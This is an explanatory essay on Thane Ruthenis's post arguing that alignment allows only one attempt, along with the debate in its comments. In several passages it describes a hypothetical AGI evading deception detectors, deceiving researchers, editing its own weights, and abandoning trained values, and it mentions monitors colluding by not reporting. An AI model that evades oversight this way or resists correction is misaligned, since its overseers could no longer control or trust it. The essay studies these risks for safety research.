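# Thane Ruthenis's "A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment"

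## What the post claims

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and how anyone would find out. Some expect to solve it the way engineers solve most problems, by building a system, fixing what goes wrong, and then building the next one. Others expect this approach to fail at the one point where a mistake is fatal. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defended the second position and traced it to a single belief about what intelligence is.

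Ruthenis describes himself as a researcher in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals, model the world and act in it. He publishes mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. The post appeared there on 2 May 2023 and drew 85 comments, according to GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum. OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven weeks earlier.

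GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Its abilities came from gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly made small changes to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors; programmers didn't write them in. Interpretability is the attempt to work out from those numbers what such a network is computing.

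Ruthenis thinks that training of this kind mostly produces heuristics, which are learned, specialised routines for solving problems of a known kind. He defines general intelligence as the ability to build a model of any new environment and plan with it at once, without first learning by trial and error there. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), in his sense, is a system with a component that does this. This is stricter than the usual meaning, a machine that can do whatever intellectual work a person can. A system that has only heuristics, however many, is pre-AGI.

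### The view he defends

Ruthenis attributes the "least forgiving" view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the independent researcher John Wentworth. He says the staff of the major AI labs do not share it.

Ruthenis argues that humanity gets one attempt at aligning AGI. Capabilities will jump when AGI arrives, and improving alignment methods by testing them on real systems and correcting their failures will not prepare anyone for that jump. If the first AGI has the wrong goals, everyone dies, and the goals have to be exactly right. Ruthenis sees no general tendency for minds to grow kinder as they grow cleverer, and he doubts that good behaviour instilled in a weak system would last once the system became far more intelligent than people.

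Ruthenis thinks developers can't make an AGI safe by leaving out its dangerous abilities. Trying to build one that can design molecular machines but can't lie is like trying to build a self-driving system that can handle red cars but not blue ones. In Ruthenis's view, designing the machines and deceiving the designers use the same ability, so developers can only shape the AGI's goals.

Ruthenis also argues that AI can't do the alignment research for us. He considers several proposals, including "oracles" that only answer questions, "simulators" that imitate a human scientist, and purpose-built research assistants. In his view, a pre-AGI system in any of these roles would produce nothing new of value, and a system that could produce something new would be an AGI and would need to be aligned first.

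Ruthenis also claims that weak interpretability tools, which learn to spot known patterns inside a network, will stop working at the AGI stage, along with other ways of supervising or containing the system. He considers strong tools promising, perhaps if they are based on a proper theory of agents, but sets the bar for them "fairly high".

Ruthenis bases all of these claims on his belief that general intelligence is binary, meaning that a system either has it or lacks it. He supports this belief partly by analogy with the threshold at which a computing device becomes able to run any program.

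On Ruthenis's account, systems above the threshold are dangerous in a new way, and systems below it are useless for the work that matters most. His claim about automated research depends on the second point, because a reader who accepted a sharp threshold but thought that a big enough stock of heuristics could do good science would have no reason to give up on AI assistance. Ruthenis argues against that possibility with the example of mathematics, which looks like the safest subject for a highly capable machine to work on. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires grasping unfamiliar abstractions and finding one's way among them. He argues that a machine that can do this also has the machinery it needs to invent deception, and that a machine that can't is "not much use".

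### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the case for having only one attempt runs as follows.

1. General intelligence is all or nothing. A system contains the general-intelligence component or it does not.
2. Once a system has the component, its capabilities jump and its thinking starts to work differently. It can now make new routines for itself instead of waiting for gradient descent to supply them.
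3. Alignment methods developed on earlier systems therefore fail, because they act on a fixed stock of heuristics and the stock is no longer fixed.
4. The system that exposes this failure is already able to overpower its makers. There is no second attempt, and a precise way of aiming such systems must exist before anyone deploys one.

Ruthenis's argument does not require the jump in step 2 to be instantaneous. He distinguishes a mechanistic discontinuity, when the component first comes together inside the system, from a slightly later capability discontinuity, when its effects become visible from outside. He grants that a "weak AGI" might exist between the two, but expects that researchers would find it very hard to catch at that stage.

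Most of the detail is in step 3. Suppose researchers find the routine a pre-AGI network uses to deceive, and attach an alarm to it. An AGI could build a new routine that does the same job in a roundabout way, and the alarm would not go off. Deleting the original routine would fail for the same reason.

Ruthenis thinks that training the system to care about people has a similar weakness, though it looks sturdier. In his view, training a pre-AGI system produces a "shard", a heuristic that pushes for a particular outcome. A shard that protects humans responds to the kinds of harm it has learned to recognise, in the settings where it learned them. When the system develops new ways of thinking about the world, harm may take a form that the shard does not react to. The general-intelligence component could even remove the shard, much as a person might see a therapist to get rid of a phobia.

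His argument for step 3 is more cautious than his list of claims. He writes that pre-AGI alignment "would not necessarily break", but concludes that it probably would not survive the transition. He reasons that a mind reflecting on its own values may end up almost anywhere, so even a strong shard in favour of humans comes with no guarantee. He states steps 1 and 4 without qualification.

Step 4 also assumes that the system produced by a jump in capability can do irreversible harm, which steps 1 to 3 do not establish. Without this assumption, someone could accept those steps and still expect to survive a first failure and try again. Ruthenis needs the assumption to hold even for an AGI that stalls slightly above human level. He says the case for it is outside the scope of his post and refers readers to other writing.

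### Where the argument comes from

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, starts his history of this disagreement in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades. In September 2021 Yudkowsky had much the same argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued that the change would be gradual.

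Much of Ruthenis's list goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which gives dozens of numbered reasons to expect catastrophe. They include the "first critical try", the comparison with red and blue cars, and the possibility that problems stay hidden at safe levels of ability and then appear all together after a sharp gain. In item 22, the closest to Ruthenis's premise, Yudkowsky asserts that a relatively simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists at all, as opposed to a heap of unrelated special-purpose tricks. Ruthenis makes this claim the basis of the argument, treats it as strictly binary, and tries to derive the rest from it.

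The other main source is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which popularised the phrase "sharp left turn". Soares uses it for the moment when a system begins to work well in domains far from its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants by giving them appetites for food and sex. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without it.

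Soares explains the asymmetry by comparing accurate thinking to a well. Minds tend to slide into it because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards ours. He imagines a company that uses video games to train a system to follow instructions and accept being switched off. The company finds this easy and concludes that alignment is easy. When the system later slides into the well, it keeps what it learned about reasoning but loses its willingness to be switched off.

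Ruthenis says that his jump is essentially the sharp left turn, but his argument, at least as he states it, requires that general intelligence not come in degrees. Soares's version can allow degrees as long as the slide into general intelligence is fast. He describes that slide as falling into a well, and remarks that humans got a long way past chimpanzees without falling very far.

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is still a good statement of what gradualists believe. Christiano concedes that powerful AI may well disempower humanity, that this may happen abruptly, and that the gap between AI with a large impact and an unrecognisable world is probably years and possibly months. He even agrees that there is, in a sense, one critical try, but he rejects the idea that nothing learned before it will help. He argues that researchers can study toy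 versions of alignment failures, including deception, while the systems are still weak.

He also objects to the idea of a leap from low intelligence to high. He argues that developers train their systems continuously as intelligence rises, so their methods never have to keep working through a huge, sudden change. He expects AI to be useful for alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, and he finds Yudkowsky's hard thresholds even less plausible than Yudkowsky's forecasts of how fast AI will progress.

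This denies the first of Ruthenis's four steps and much of the second. Christiano agrees with Ruthenis that the last test can't be retaken. Their practical dispute is over whether the earlier tests measure the same thing as the last one.

Ruthenis says that he does not speak for Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth, and that they disagree with some of his framings or with the weight he gives to this one belief. His wording is, for example, stricter than theirs on how exact an AGI's values must be. Yudkowsky says he would settle for an AGI that carries out a decisive task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people. Soares accepts the same standard and recommends giving the first AGI a limited goal and leaving the full question of human values for later.

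John Wentworth (2021) also distrusts iteration, but for a reason that would hold even if Ruthenis's premise of a threshold were false. In *The Plan*, he argues that researchers do not yet understand alignment well enough to recognise an improvement when they make one, and compares their position to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon.

### How pessimistic he is

Ruthenis says that alignment is neither impossible nor too hard to solve in practice, though his title and repeated use of the word "doomed" may suggest that he thinks it is hopeless. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 90% or more, cites Wentworth as giving survival better than even odds, and says he leans towards Wentworth.

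The figure he borrows had a slightly different meaning in the original. In *The Plan*, Wentworth gives his own research programme a better than 50/50 chance of working in time, with a median guess of 10 to 15 years for the time available. The programme is to clear up the basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values. The paraphrase is fair, since success would presumably mean survival, but Wentworth's optimism is about a particular line of theoretical work rather than the field's prospects in general.

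Ruthenis combines better-than-even odds with what he calls skepticism "to the point of dismissiveness" about a large share of current alignment research. He rules out muddling through with shortcuts and second chances. At the end of 2023 he wrote that he was fairly optimistic about reaching a robust solution through agent foundations, with 2030 as a "semi-arbitrary" deadline. He quoted those words in *Research Agenda* in September 2025 and added that he was pretty satisfied with how things were turning out.

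## Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Ruthenis admits that it may seem strange to look for one clean property behind all general intelligence, since human thinking is messy and nobody fully understands it. He tries to make the idea seem less strange with two analogies from mathematics. Turing-completeness is a capability that a system either has or lacks, and probability theory is a way of reasoning that has only one correct form.

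### Two analogies from mathematics

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Nearly all programming languages qualify. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, does not. It can check that the brackets in a formula match only up to some depth of nesting, and adding states raises that limit without removing it. With an unlimited tape to write on, the machine can handle any depth. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis stresses that a system "just short" of Turing-completeness is qualitatively weaker than a Turing-complete one, since only the latter can imitate any other computing system.

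For probability, he cites the opening chapters of E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*. Jaynes uses numbers to represent how strongly someone believes each statement, and sets a few sensible requirements, such as that two valid ways of working out the same answer should agree. He shows that only the ordinary rules of probability meet these requirements, so anyone who uses different rules will sometimes contradict themselves.

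Ruthenis needs general intelligence to be both all or nothing and the same in every mind that has it, and each analogy supports only half of that. Turing-completeness is binary, but there are countless ways to achieve it, some of them bizarre. Probability theory is unique, but reasoners can follow it more or less closely, and some weather forecasters are better calibrated than others. Jaynes's result also determines which answers are right, but not how a mind finds them. Ruthenis presents the analogies only as a way "to normalize the idea", so he still has to make the case for intelligence itself.

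### Can people model anything?

Ruthenis starts from the claim that human intelligence is Turing-complete. He argues that people can model any mathematical object, partly because they can group many small things into one large one and reason about that. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. The group follows different rules from its parts, and people can learn those rules too. He concludes that if mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand any environment. Some systems are too big to hold in the head, but Ruthenis considers this only a difference of quantity, which pen and paper may be able to overcome.

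This argument depends heavily on the pen and paper. No brain is Turing-complete, since that takes unlimited memory, and one commenter pointed out that deliberate thought can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps. A person with a notebook can go much further, but so can a finite automaton with a tape. In both cases the combination is universal, and people had to invent writing before they could use it.

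Ruthenis says that we have yet to observe anything we can't model, and a commenter asked how we would know if we had. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes the same objection more bluntly in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), which quotes him as saying that human generality is an illusion, because people are general only over the problems they can imagine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but defended the generality of brains "in the Turing Machine sense". His defence has the same weakness as Ruthenis's, since what a system can do with unlimited time and memory implies little about what a particular brain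 can learn in a lifetime.

### Does every capable agent need this ability?

Ruthenis also argues that any agent living in the world would need the ability he ascribes to people. The agent is part of the world, so the world is too big to fit inside its mind, and it has to work with summaries. Good summaries are possible because the world is full of regularities. But an agent that has mastered chemistry can't tell in advance what sort of objects it will meet in biology or geopolitics, so it has to be able to model whatever it meets.

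The closest thing to a proof of this came two years after the post. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent in a finite environment with fixed rules. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. They proved that anyone who can see how such an agent would act on different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the recovered value is at most

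√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible subgoals and see which one it pursues. Its choices show which outcome is more likely, so its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) must already contain that information.

This supports the idea that competence requires a model of the world, but it is poor support for a sharp threshold at the high end of capability. Take an event with probability one half and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The guaranteed maximum error in the probability recovered from the agent is about 0.75 when it can handle chains of two subgoals, 0.24 at eleven, and 0.07 at 101, so the model improves gradually as the agent does. The only abrupt change is at the low end, where Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover any model from an agent that cares only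 about the immediate result of its next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof and finds that less general agents already contain enough information for a model.

Both results concern a model of the agent's own environment. Ruthenis's claim is much stronger, since it requires the ability to model environments the agent has never encountered.

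### The exchange with cfoster0

A commenter called cfoster0 used Ruthenis's Turing analogy to argue against him. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. A computer with a single instruction can pass it, and so can Rule 110, a one-dimensional row of cells that update according to their neighbours. It is also the last threshold of its kind, so later improvements in computing have come from better programs and more memory. If minds are similar, perhaps the recurrent neural networks of 1995 had already passed the threshold, and researchers can work on post-threshold systems today. cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see in that case, and what he would expect if there were no threshold.

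Ruthenis answered that without a threshold, animals' minds would vary far more, people would generalise worse, and much of the world would be beyond our comprehension. We would often see an octopus do a series of things that worked out well for it and be unable to understand why. But we can usually explain what an animal is doing, even when it is better at the task than we are. This is also a fair reply to LeCun, because other species could reveal problems that people can't imagine. It is weaker evidence that general intelligence is all or nothing, since a large difference of degree would also let people understand octopuses.

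Ruthenis replied to the suggestion that the threshold is low by saying that good old-fashioned AI, which relied on hand-written rules, would have succeeded last century if that were true. He thinks general intelligence is simple in outline but becomes useful only with a critical mass of heuristics and concepts.

cfoster0 didn't accept the inference. The ability to run any program doesn't help anyone find a good one, so a system could be past the threshold and still need decades of expensive learning. Nor did cfoster0 think that the old approach had failed, pointing to planning algorithms, proof assistants and computer algebra. As for animals and the universe, both had once been as mysterious to people as to any other species. Language let people pool what they had learned, and understanding accumulated.

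cfoster0 then asked where the sharp change was supposed to be, and went through three possibilities:

- In the architecture of a mind, there is a real threshold, which a system crosses when it combines memory with a simple controller. Many animals crossed it long ago, and so did computers.
- In the algorithm, there are already several general-purpose candidates. None is efficient across the board, and cfoster0 saw no reason to think that people run one that other animals lack.
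- In the content, meaning the concepts and skills a mind has acquired, people really are far ahead. But they got there gradually, and machine-learning researchers are used to supervising this kind of change.

Ruthenis chose the architecture and refined his definition. He wrote that a universally capable system needs a mechanism that can build arbitrary abstractions to describe new environments, and a planner that can use any abstraction the mechanism builds. He used "general intelligence" to mean only the planner, and said the planner is all or nothing because the mechanism is Turing-complete. Without the planner, a system could form a good picture of a new environment and still have to learn by trial and error what to do there.

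This is more precise than the post, which described general intelligence in several ways, including as a "heuristics generator" and as an ability to adapt immediately while still pursuing a goal. In every version, the planner needs an objective but can accept any. The inheritance claim is less convincing, because Turing-completeness only determines what the planner can accept as input. A planner may accept every possible abstraction and still plan well with some and badly with most.

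Another commenter thought the definition would also cover gradient descent on a large network, which can learn almost anything. Ruthenis disagreed because people have to supply the data and the measure of success, and change them when the environment changes. A generally intelligent training process would have to do this without help from another general intelligence.

### An hour with the rules of tic-tac-toe

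To show what the planner does, Ruthenis asked cfoster0 to imagine losing all memory of tic-tac-toe, then being told the rules and given an hour to think before playing a few games against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects that almost anyone would win easily. He thinks they would start by studying the rules, rather than by playing random games in their head and noticing what worked. For example, they could work out that the centre square is a good place to start because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each edge square on two. They would play through imaginary games only after they had a few such ideas.

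Computers have been able to do something like this for a long time. In general game playing, a program is given the rules of a game it has never seen, written in a formal language, and must play it. *Regular Games* (2025) credits the field's public profile to an annual international competition that ran from 2005 to 2016. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) proves that Ludii's language can describe any finite game, including games with chance and hidden information. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that these programs are in one respect more general than AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion chess and Go program, because people have to design AlphaZero's inputs and outputs for each game.

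A program of this kind could search every possible game of tic-tac-toe and beat a random opponent without having played before, so winning is not a sign of general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense. He can answer that exhaustive search is just practice by simulation, and that his example was about deriving good ideas from the rules alone. In that case, the evidence has to be about how people think when they meet a new game.

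Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, ran almost exactly this experiment, with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one study, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a simple model of a novice, which simulates a handful of games, looking one move ahead at each turn to check whether a move helps its own line or blocks its opponent's. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%, and one that moved at random accounted for 47%. When 302 other people played some of the games for the first time,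 the novice model also explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games.

Ruthenis was right that people play sensibly from the first move without practice. But the process looks modest, since a few general rules of thumb and a shallow search explain nearly all of their play, with no sign of a powerful planner. He could reply that Collins and colleagues wrote those rules themselves, and that general intelligence is what lets people come up with them. The study doesn't settle that. All its games involved placing pieces on a grid, usually to make a line, which most people have done before. The model did worse on some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses.

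### Where the two stopped

cfoster0's response to the new definition was that computers already combine Turing-completeness with planning. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and chooses the action with the best expected result. It is impossible to run, and cfoster0 knew of no case where an approximation to it had brought gains comparable to those from other changes in AI. The real progress, on this view, is in those other changes.

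Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is the algorithm that finds those other changes. He compared people with an animal that comes across a new fruit. The animal tries it and learns from the taste, at the same time, what the fruit is and whether to eat it. People can form a concept by thinking about it and then use it before any experience has taught them how. cfoster0 objected that this comparison is unfair to animals, which can form new concepts from what they see and try but have no language in which anyone could explain the rules of a game to them. "The scientific method" is a general strategy, but in cfoster0's view it explains very little of what science has achieved without the centuries of detailed work that people did with it.

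By the end, cfoster0 was asking why anyone should add a special property to the explanation of the gap between humans and animals, when language and culture were enough to explain it. Ruthenis said the two explanations were "synonymous", because language and culture are impossible without the property. He suggested that the discussion could go no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments. cfoster0 agreed that the question was empirical and left it there.

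Ruthenis's last move made his claim much harder to test, since any evidence that culture is important now also counts as evidence for the property. Another commenter added a better argument for his side. If the abilities that many animals share are enough for culture, it is odd that no other species has developed one like ours. Something must have started humans off, but it could have been a small improvement that culture then multiplied.

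Earlier in the thread, cfoster0 suggested that many animals might already have the general-intelligence algorithm and be running it on poorer content. "Eh, I can grant that," Ruthenis replied, adding that a weak AGI is hard to tell from a very good set of heuristics. Neither of them seemed to notice how much this concession matters. If many animals already have the algorithm, the great gap between chimpanzees and people might not mark the threshold of general intelligence.

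### A threshold with a slope in front of it

Another commenter liked the idea of a threshold but thought it strange to score GPT-4's general intelligence at zero. They proposed a geometric series instead, which starts with some amount *a* and adds *r* times as much in each round as in the round before. If *r* is below 1, the total *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … approaches *a*/(1 − *r*). The commenter didn't define *r*, but one natural reading is the amount of new ability that each unit of ability helps to produce. The middle column below gives the total from the commenter's formula, and the right-hand column gives the total after 20 rounds.

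| *r* | Total with unlimited rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*a* | 2*a* |
| 0.8 | 5*a* | 4.9*a* |
| 0.9 | 10*a* | 8.8*a* |
| 1.0 | no limit | 20*a* |
| 1.1 | no limit | 57*a* |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.5*a*, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5*a*. There is still a threshold at 1, but a system at 0.9 is five times as capable as one at 0.5, which undermines Ruthenis's claim that everything short of AGI is useless for serious research. With a limited number of rounds, capability rises steeply around 1 but has no threshold there. Real systems have limited time, computing power and data, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. The series is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *r* for a mind or shown that it rises steadily.

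### The Jenga tower

One commenter objected to the way Ruthenis argues, saying that his post depends on other posts, which depend on still more posts, like a Jenga tower that collapses when anyone removes a piece. Even with 90% confidence in each piece, a tower of more than ten pieces would probably be wrong. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them are true falls below one half at seven assumptions and is about 35% (0.9¹⁰) at ten.

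Ruthenis answered that his view rests on much evidence about human thought and behaviour, and that many of its features are "one storey tall". His example was people's wish to be consistent in their decisions over many years. The commenter replied that people are bad at being consistent, so evolution can't have selected very strongly for it. Ruthenis admitted that he had not kept a list of the studies behind his model, and said he would try to collect some.

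The 35% figure depends on the assumptions being independent, and Ruthenis's are not. He derives most of his conclusions from one belief, so if it is true, many of the others become more likely. Ten claims with a 90% chance each could all be true with a probability as high as 90%, if they are either all true or all false, or as low as zero, if at least one is always false. The number of assumptions also depends on how finely a critic divides the argument. Another commenter pointed out that the complaint would be more useful if it identified a fragile assumption.

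### Whether the threshold lies ahead

The most fragile assumption is that the threshold, if it exists, is still ahead of us. Ruthenis has good grounds for thinking that some capabilities are binary, and cfoster0 agreed that a mind's architecture can be universal or not. But Ruthenis himself calls both of his mathematical examples "low bars", and existing systems may already have cleared a low bar. One commenter agreed that universality is binary, but expected systems to reach it through steady improvement and thought that the language models of 2023 might already have it.

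Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, whose argument Johnson describes, concluded that current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. They may be wrong, and a system could meet their standards without having Ruthenis's planner. Still, people who agree that general intelligence is real can disagree about whether the same systems have it.

Ruthenis places the threshold in the future because he thinks a planner needs a critical mass of heuristics and concepts before it is useful. That is a reasonable hypothesis about learning, but it doesn't draw on Turing or Jaynes, and he doesn't estimate how large that mass must be. His argument still needs the hypothesis, because if existing systems have already crossed the threshold, researchers are already testing their alignment methods on them.

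## Whether a threshold leaves only one attempt

Even if general intelligence is all or nothing and no system has it yet, humanity might get more than one attempt at aligning it, because the first AGI might be too weak to do much harm. Researchers could practise on it, watch their methods fail and try again. Ruthenis raises this objection in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* and agrees that it works in theory, but gives three reasons to expect that researchers will waste the opportunity or never get it.

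### A weak AGI

The time for practice would fall between the mechanistic discontinuity, when the general-intelligence component first forms, and the capability discontinuity, when its effects become obvious. Ruthenis illustrates this gap with humans, who remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

In his view, every mind with the component is equally general, but minds differ in how much they get out of it. The component may have little computing power, as some people have a small working memory. The mind may seldom use it, as when people aren't concentrating. Instincts may overrule it, and the mind may lack practice directing it. A system with all these handicaps would be a weak AGI, and it couldn't easily overpower anyone.

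In a footnote, Ruthenis predicts that the first AGI will be "pretty powerful from the start", perhaps because the component will grow out of an earlier planning module that already has plenty of memory and authority. He assumes a weak start for the sake of argument because he thinks his conclusion holds even then.

### Why he expects no useful practice

One reason is that a weak AGI is mostly a pre-AGI system. Heuristics determine nearly everything it does, so researchers who experiment on it will mostly learn about heuristics. Methods that ignore the general-intelligence component will seem to work, and methods aimed at it will seem a waste of money. Researchers will have to deal with the component only once it dominates the system's behaviour, and Ruthenis thinks the system will probably be well above human level by then. In December 2023 he applied similar reasoning to the empirical study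 of language models. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the encouraging findings and the older theoretical worries are largely compatible, because they are about different kinds of system.

This reasoning holds only if the component goes from negligible to dominant quickly. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of the deception that comes from heuristics and none that comes from the component. If the component causes 1% of all deception, the alarm catches 98% of the total. At 10% it catches 89%, and at 30% it catches 69%. Researchers who kept testing the alarm could see it getting worse long before the component took over, unless the system hid the cases they needed to see. People are also a partial counterexample, because Ruthenis thinks nearly everyone has the component, and it influences human behaviour enough to produce science without making anyone superhuman.

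Another reason is what Ruthenis calls an "agency overhang". Language models already have heuristics far more advanced than any animal's instincts, although developers have hardly trained them to pursue goals and may not know how. Once someone finds out how, the first AGI will have far more computing power and training than it needs. It could pass from the threshold to superintelligence within a few steps of a single training run, leaving no gap between the two. In the comments, Ruthenis compared AI to a technology that needs ten components, nine of which engineers can already build. They may be close to finishing even if they have made no progress on the tenth. He guessed that the missing piece would be an advance about as large as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

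The remaining reason is that nobody may recognise a weak AGI. It would behave much like a pre-AGI system with an enormous stock of heuristics, and Ruthenis didn't think anyone had a reliable way to tell the two apart. He was not completely sure that the language models of 2023 were still below the threshold.

The overhang and the unrecognised AGI are different scenarios. With an overhang, the gap is too short to use. If existing models might already be weak AGIs, the gap may have lasted for years, and researchers have time but don't know what to look for. Only the overhang would make practice impossible. In the rest of his case, Ruthenis predicts that researchers will study the wrong part of the system, and researchers who believed him could try to avoid that mistake.

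### Catching it during training

Ruthenis suggests a way to get a weak AGI to study even if there is an overhang. Researchers would build tools that recognise the general-intelligence component inside a network, run them throughout training, and stop training as soon as the tools detect it.

He thinks this could be part of a workable plan, but calls it "by no means trivial". The tools for it don't exist, and the transition could be very fast, so developers would have to pause often to inspect the network, which would make training slower and more expensive. The weak AGI might also be dangerous already, as an uploaded copy of a human genius would be. Even after catching it, researchers would have to make sure their experiments affected the component and not just the heuristics around it.

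Interpretability is still far from able to support this. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call the field "still quite nascent" and note that it can't yet expose a misaligned model that passes its tests by pretending to be aligned.

Ruthenis's proposal also requires a detector for a structure that nobody has identified in any network. Researchers would have no confirmed example to test the detector on, so if it found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the structure was absent.

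### Why earlier methods would fail

Ruthenis expects existing methods to fail because they depend on a fixed set of heuristics, and an AGI would keep producing new ones. He compares its arrival to "grokking", in which a network gradually builds internal machinery during training and then suddenly gets much better at a task once the machinery is complete. From outside, researchers would see only the sudden improvement.

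An AGI's makers could prevent it from forming new heuristics to replace the ones they had removed, but then, in Ruthenis's view, it would no longer be an AGI. In a footnote, he imagines getting around this by pairing an AGI that can rewrite its mental routines with a second AGI whose only job is to delete one particular routine whenever the first creates it. The pair would lack the ability that routine provides as long as the second AGI did its job, so the makers would first have to align the second AGI.

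A commenter doubted that mathematical ability and the ability to deceive are as inseparable as Ruthenis claims. Mathematicians have higher rates of diagnosed autism than the general population, and the classic tests for autism measure how well someone infers other people's false beliefs. Ruthenis replied that autistic people can reason about deception as well as anyone, and that many of them work out deliberately what others do by instinct. He thought an AGI would be better at this than people, since it would have more control over its own heuristics. The example at least suggests that a general mind can still be very uneven, which could help researchers working with a weak AGI.

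Reflection could also change the values that training instilled. Ruthenis gives the example of a kind person who comes to endorse murder while reasoning as a detached utilitarian. This is a fair objection to any guarantee that those values will last, but we can't infer from a few examples how often reflection goes wrong.

Ruthenis makes a related argument about simulators, which are models that imitate whoever might have written a piece of text. Some researchers hope that a simulator would be safe because, like the laws of physics, it would have no goals of its own, even while imitating someone who does. He answers that a language model can't literally simulate the world, because that would take far too much computation, so it imitates people using heuristics. If it became an AGI, those heuristics would control a process that pursues goals, and he sees no reason why that process's goal would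 be to predict text.

The last method is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Ruthenis argues that the supervisors would have to be pre-AGI, since nobody knows how to align anything stronger, and that they could not keep up with an AGI's changing thoughts. Shah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this mismatch, in which two copies of the same model look for flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. The critic is as capable as the system it criticises, and it is rewarded for finding flaws whatever its values are. They also treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. But they warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and choose not to report another system's bad behaviour, so these measures do not fully solve Ruthenis's problem.

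### If the jump ends at human level

One commenter asked whether any humans have general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense and, if so, why an AGI wouldn't be like them, generally unable to take over the world. Ruthenis answered that nearly all people have it, but their brains are limited in size and they can't rewrite their own instincts. He saw no reason for an AGI to stop at the same level.

The commenter had suggested that the sudden part of the growth could end at or below human level and that growth could then continue gradually, letting researchers iterate on the systems in between. The commenter added that current models can't obtain more computing power or retrain themselves without human help, and that most people in the models' position couldn't either.

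Ruthenis replied that training would do this for them, by giving the general-intelligence component more resources and more control over the rest of the network. The commenter couldn't see how that would happen in a network with a current design, except in two exotic ways. The model might break into the computer it was running on and edit its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Or it might come to treat text as a programming language and write things that changed its behavior at the next step. Ruthenis had something like the second in mind, and thought that an AGI would almost certainly need some ability to reprogram itself while running. The commenter suggested that developers could identify and avoid designs that allow this, and Ruthenis agreed that the idea was worth pursuing.

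The commenter also proposed increasing the resources of a nearly human-level system very slowly, so that a somewhat subhuman AGI would become a mildly superhuman one and researchers could recognise it at that point. Ruthenis called this "workable at the core", but he thought that even an AGI with the abilities of a human genius could kill everyone and would be good at deceiving researchers. He wanted to detect it at or below the level of an average person, although its behaviour at that level would not reveal that it was an AGI.

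This concession is considerable, because if slow scaling can work, a threshold does not by itself limit humanity to one attempt. Ruthenis's argument also depends on a mildly superhuman system being lethal, which the commenter doubted. Even if one existed, there might not be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies. The commenter suggested strengthening the world's defences so that researchers could study such systems more safely.

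Another commenter thought several attempts were possible, but only if three conditions held. Researchers would have to be able to contain a slightly superhuman AGI in a secure, censored simulation. The leading labs would have to take more care in response to near misses short of extinction, before any AGI deceived them. The experiments would have to be useful, without anyone releasing the AGI by accident or wrongly believing that they had fixed it. The commenter said that if any one of these failed, the other two would be useless.

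### A jump or a steeper slope

The commenter who had asked about humans also expected systems to become universal through steady improvement. In this view, the trends underlying universality, such as the complexity and generality of a system's heuristics, are probably continuous, so capabilities need not jump when a system crosses the threshold. The commenter expected alignment problems to be much the same on both sides of the threshold, so practice before it would remain useful afterward.

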